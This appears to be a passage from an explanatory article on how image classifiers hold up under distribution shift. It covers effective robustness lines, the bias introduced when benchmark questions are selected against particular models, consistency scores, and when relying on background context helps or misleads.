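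Accuracies can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the analyst usually fits the line after stretching both axes. One common choice is the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose those odds halve on the shifted set for every ordinary model. On the logit scale this is a straight line, and in ordinary accuracies it is

β(x) = x / (2 − x).

A model that scores 75% on the reference set has odds of 3 to 1 of being correct. The line predicts odds of 1.5 to 1 on the shifted set, or 60%. It predicts 33.3% for a model that scores 50% on the reference set, and 81.8% for one that scores 90%. Models that match these predictions drop by 15, 16.7 and 8.2 points respectively, but all three have an effective robustness of zero.

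Taori and colleagues pair this with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that results from modifying a model. A useful modification should improve both. On video frames chosen to make each model fail, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness for ResNet-50 was −8.5 points. They lay above the line because their reference accuracy had fallen so far.

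The line also depends on which models the analyst uses to fit it. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers were trained on photographs much like the reference set, while CLIP was not. The smaller CLIP model beat ResNet-101 by 7.5 points on ObjectNet despite a much lower ImageNet score. If ResNet-101 is near the line, CLIP's effective robustness is more than 7.5 points, because the line predicts a lower ObjectNet score for a model with a lower ImageNet score. Part of that advantage may come from ImageNet being a less familiar test for CLIP, rather than from CLIP being better at recognizing objects in unusual rooms.

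### Do gains on synthetic distortions carry over to photographs?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including both natural and synthetic shifts. Using 78 ordinary models, they fitted lines that predict accuracy under shift from reference accuracy. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

Most robustness methods left models near the line for these natural shifts. Training on far more data helped a little in some cases. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23 points.

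Gains on synthetic distortions did little to predict gains on ImageNetV2. Among models trained in unusual ways, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial images. Sampling noise may have lowered these correlations somewhat, because few models were more than two points from the ImageNetV2 line and a single score on 10,000 images has a standard error of nearly half a point. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts, so sampling noise is unlikely to fully explain the weak correlations.

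Hendrycks and colleagues found a clear exception in DeepAugment with AugMix, which raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues put the method's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped with ImageNet-C's synthetic corruptions helped with these photographs.

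The same methods did little for other shifts. In a test on shopfronts, ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on French ones. The distortion methods gave error rates between 55.4% and 59.3% on the French pictures. On clothing photographs that varied in size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom, no method improved substantially more than its gain on ordinary pictures would predict.

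The two teams' results are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Training on distorted images helps when a shift changes texture or sharpness, but there is little evidence that it helps with unfamiliar places or viewpoints, so a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that a model will recognize cows on beaches. Later experiments with CLIP also suggested that varied training images are the main source of effective robustness.

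A model that does well on one natural shift may not do well on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined this in language models, after removing the part of each score that performance on unshifted data predicted. For the same pair of shifted test sets, the remaining scores could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another.

### Why the accuracies often fall on a line

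In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models and found similar lines in many other datasets. The line had an R² of 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, with models scored on the worst region. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images usually moved it along the line.

Some shifts didn't follow the pattern. Among networks that scored 95% on tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. For camera traps at new locations, the linear fit had an R² of 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained from scratch.

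Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on bell-shaped distributions. In a simplified version, a classifier adds up evidence for one of two classes, and its total has an average m in favour of the correct class and a spread s. Its accuracy is Φ(m / s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If a shift multiplies m / s by the same factor k for every classifier, then

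Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = k · Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

which is a straight line on the stretched scale. This happens if the classes become harder to tell apart in the same proportion for everyone. If the shift adds noise that affects some kinds of evidence more than others, k differs between classifiers and the points scatter.

Adding context to this model shows what a line can hide. If the object and its background are equally good clues, each with a mean of 1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that gives them weights a and b has accuracy Φ((a + b) / √(a² + b²)). If the background then favours the wrong class just as strongly, accuracy becomes Φ((a − b) / √(a² + b²)). The table shows these accuracies as percentages.

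| Weights on object and background | Reference set | Both clues half as strong | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.1 |
| 2 and 1 | 91.0 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| 1 and 1 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

When both clues weaken, the three classifiers fall exactly on a line and have the same effective robustness, even though one ignores the background and another gives it half the weight. When the background clue reverses, so does the order of the classifiers. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this kind of change a correlation shift and distinguishes it from a diversity shift, where the inputs are new but the process that produces them stays the same.

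### When a line is a warning

According to Li's summary, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that models' accuracies on the original and shifted sets fall along a line when the shifted set keeps the association between misleading cues and labels, and that reversing this association should break that pattern. If cows in both sets mostly stand on grass, a model that relies on grass will do well on both, so the benchmark can't identify models that would fail without the grass.

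*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label well in two groups of images, but the relationship is reversed in a third. Several standard training methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups but did poorly on the third. Adding another group with the familiar colour rule didn't solve the problem, but adding one with the reversed rule brought the lowest accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

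*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, on seven collections of datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of the methods it tested that were designed for unfamiliar data. Preserved cues could also help explain this result. If the background still helps to identify the object in the test images, a method that learns to ignore it loses accuracy. The methods may also not work well, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

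A linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets doesn't prove that the cues remain in the shifted set. ObjectNet's builders assigned rooms at random, yet accuracy on ObjectNet still follows ImageNet accuracy closely. If stronger models use both object and background better but weigh them in the same proportion, their scores on both test sets can rise together even when the background is misleading. A break in the linear relationship doesn't prove that a cue reversed, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

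An average over a whole test set can also hide images where the usual relationship fails. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 80% on 900 images, but on another 100, A scores 60% and B 40%. Over all 1,000 images, B leads by 76% to 69%, which hides the reversal on the smaller group. OODSelect, a method from Salaudeen and colleagues, uses the gradients of models' outputs to choose subsets of images in which an analyst can examine the relationship. According to Li, the relationships found in these subsets persisted for models that weren't used to choose the images. Chance agreement among the selecting models is therefore an unlikely explanation, but someone still has to look at the images to find out which cue is responsible.

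Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labels also do poorly when cues are reversed. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that such methods failed on datasets whose groups combined classes with strongly misleading attributes, but worked much better when the groups were ordinary classes.

### Test images that models got wrong

A benchmark builder can make a test harder by keeping only the images that a model fails on. ImageNet-A's builders downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes these as images that classifiers should be able to classify, and shows examples where the network seems to have relied on the background.

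ImageNet-A has 200 classes, so guessing would score 0.5%. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to that. Among the strongest models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This is partly because ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong, so a new model can score higher just by making different mistakes. The same thing happened with Swag, a language test whose builders had also filtered out questions that models found easy. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and a new model scored 86% two months later.

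Selection lowers the scores of the models used for it more than the scores of others. Suppose several equally good models each answer 70% of candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the builder keeps only the questions that one of them misses, that model scores 0% and the rest still score 70%. If the builder uses four models and keeps a question when at least one of them misses it, each of the four scores

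(0.7 − 0.7⁴) / (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 60.5%,

while a fifth model scores 70%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the selected questions would usually be harder for the fifth model too, and the difference would be smaller.

Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) used the second procedure to build *WorldBench*. They collected 2,000 varied images and wrote a four-choice question about each, revising it until at least one of three or four strong models answered incorrectly. They switched to newer models as these came out, so not every question was tested against the same models. In their results, they mark the models used to revise the questions, so readers can treat those models' scores with more caution.

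Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the marked models, scored highest, at 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't marked, came second with 61.8%. The selection probably reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, but we don't know by how much, because only 542 questions went through a panel that included it. GPT-5.4 scored 53.0% with the low reasoning setting used in selection and 58.2% with a high setting. We can't tell how much of that 5-point gain came from extra reasoning rather than from the selection.

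Marking which models were used to select the images is useful but doesn't remove the bias. It is better to select with one half of the classifiers and test the other half on new photographs, as Li did. Testing separate models removes the direct penalty on those used for selection, and using new photographs removes the part of the difficulty that came from luck with particular images. Another option is to filter the reference set in the same way, as ImageNet-D did for comparison. None of these methods makes the chosen images typical, so the scores still can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

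Images that every model misses are better evidence of a shared weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 461 of 2,876 questions on each of three attempts, including 61.8% of the counting questions. As with ImageNet-D, though, people need to check that the labels are correct.

### Right once or right every time

A model can also be right on one picture and wrong on a nearly identical one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text and images, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

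If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency score must fall as more answers in a row have to be right. It would get four in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. If its errors instead always fell on the same 3% of questions, its consistency score would stay at 97% however many answers were required. A consistency score therefore means little without the single-try score and the number of answers that had to be right. Comparing the two scores shows whether errors are scattered across questions or concentrated on a few.

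Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions over-represent tasks on which models are unreliable. The best models' error rates on simple questions in general are probably lower than the rates measured here.

Rewording a question has similar effects. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on rewordings of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Of the problems it had failed in the original wording, the median model solved 64% in at least one other wording. It also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved.

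The same measure would suit composites and renders, which already show one object on several backgrounds. Suppose two models each average 80% accuracy over five backgrounds. The first recognises the same 80% of objects on every background, so its consistency score is also 80%. The second model's errors are spread independently over objects and backgrounds, so changing the background often changes whether it recognises an object. Its consistency score is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, the share of objects it recognises on all five backgrounds.

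### Is it a mistake to use the background?

All these measures count an answer as wrong if the background misled the model. But the background is often good evidence. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every link between objects and backgrounds as a harmful shortcut. In one of their examples, a dog is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. In another, the setting helps identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. But snow around a cheetah in South Africa wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

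A sensible model would weigh the two kinds of evidence. If an object's appearance and its background are independent once we know the class, and cows and camels are equally common, then

odds of cow to camel = (evidence from the object) × (evidence from the background).

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, but sand is nine times as common behind camels as behind cows. If a blurry shape on sand looks three times as likely to be a cow as a camel from its shape alone, the sand brings the odds to 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and "camel" is the better answer. If a clear view makes a cow 900 times as likely, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a cow. A model that still answers "camel" for the clear view has given the background too much weight, but the same answer for the blurry shape is a reasonable guess, even if the label says "cow".

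The calculation also assumes that sand will appear behind each animal as often as it did in training. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers often call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalise in the specific ways they want. By that standard, the link between cows and grass is spurious for a model that sorts holiday photographs, but perhaps not for one that processes images from a camera fixed above a pasture.

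Discouraging models from using context can lower their accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on growing proportions of pictures with misleading cues. As the proportion grew, accuracy rose on pictures with other kinds of misleading cue but fell on pictures without any. Janouskova and colleagues similarly found that crops helped on ObjectNet but hurt on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

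They therefore classify both the whole picture and several crops. Their program multiplies the model's confidence in each crop by a detector's score for how likely the crop is to contain an object. It uses the best crop's answer only if this product exceeds a similar product for the whole picture. They report that the combination comes close to the better of the two approaches in most settings and often beats both. A classifier can evidently handle misleading backgrounds without discarding useful ones.

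In a fair test, the builder would first check whether the object itself provides enough evidence to identify it. People could judge crops without the surroundings, much as they did in the viewing-time experiment on ImageNet and ObjectNet. If they easily recognise a cow in the crop, a model that misses it on a beach has clearly made a mistake, but if they can't, a wrong answer mostly reflects the builder's choice of an unlikely scene.

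The test should also include partly hidden objects in their usual settings, where ignoring the background lowers accuracy. Suppose a model that uses context scores 80% on clear objects in unusual settings and 70% on partly hidden objects in usual ones, while a model that ignores context scores 90% and 40%. The second model would score higher on a test with only the first kind of image. On a test with both kinds, it would score higher only if more than three-quarters of the images showed clear objects in unusual settings.
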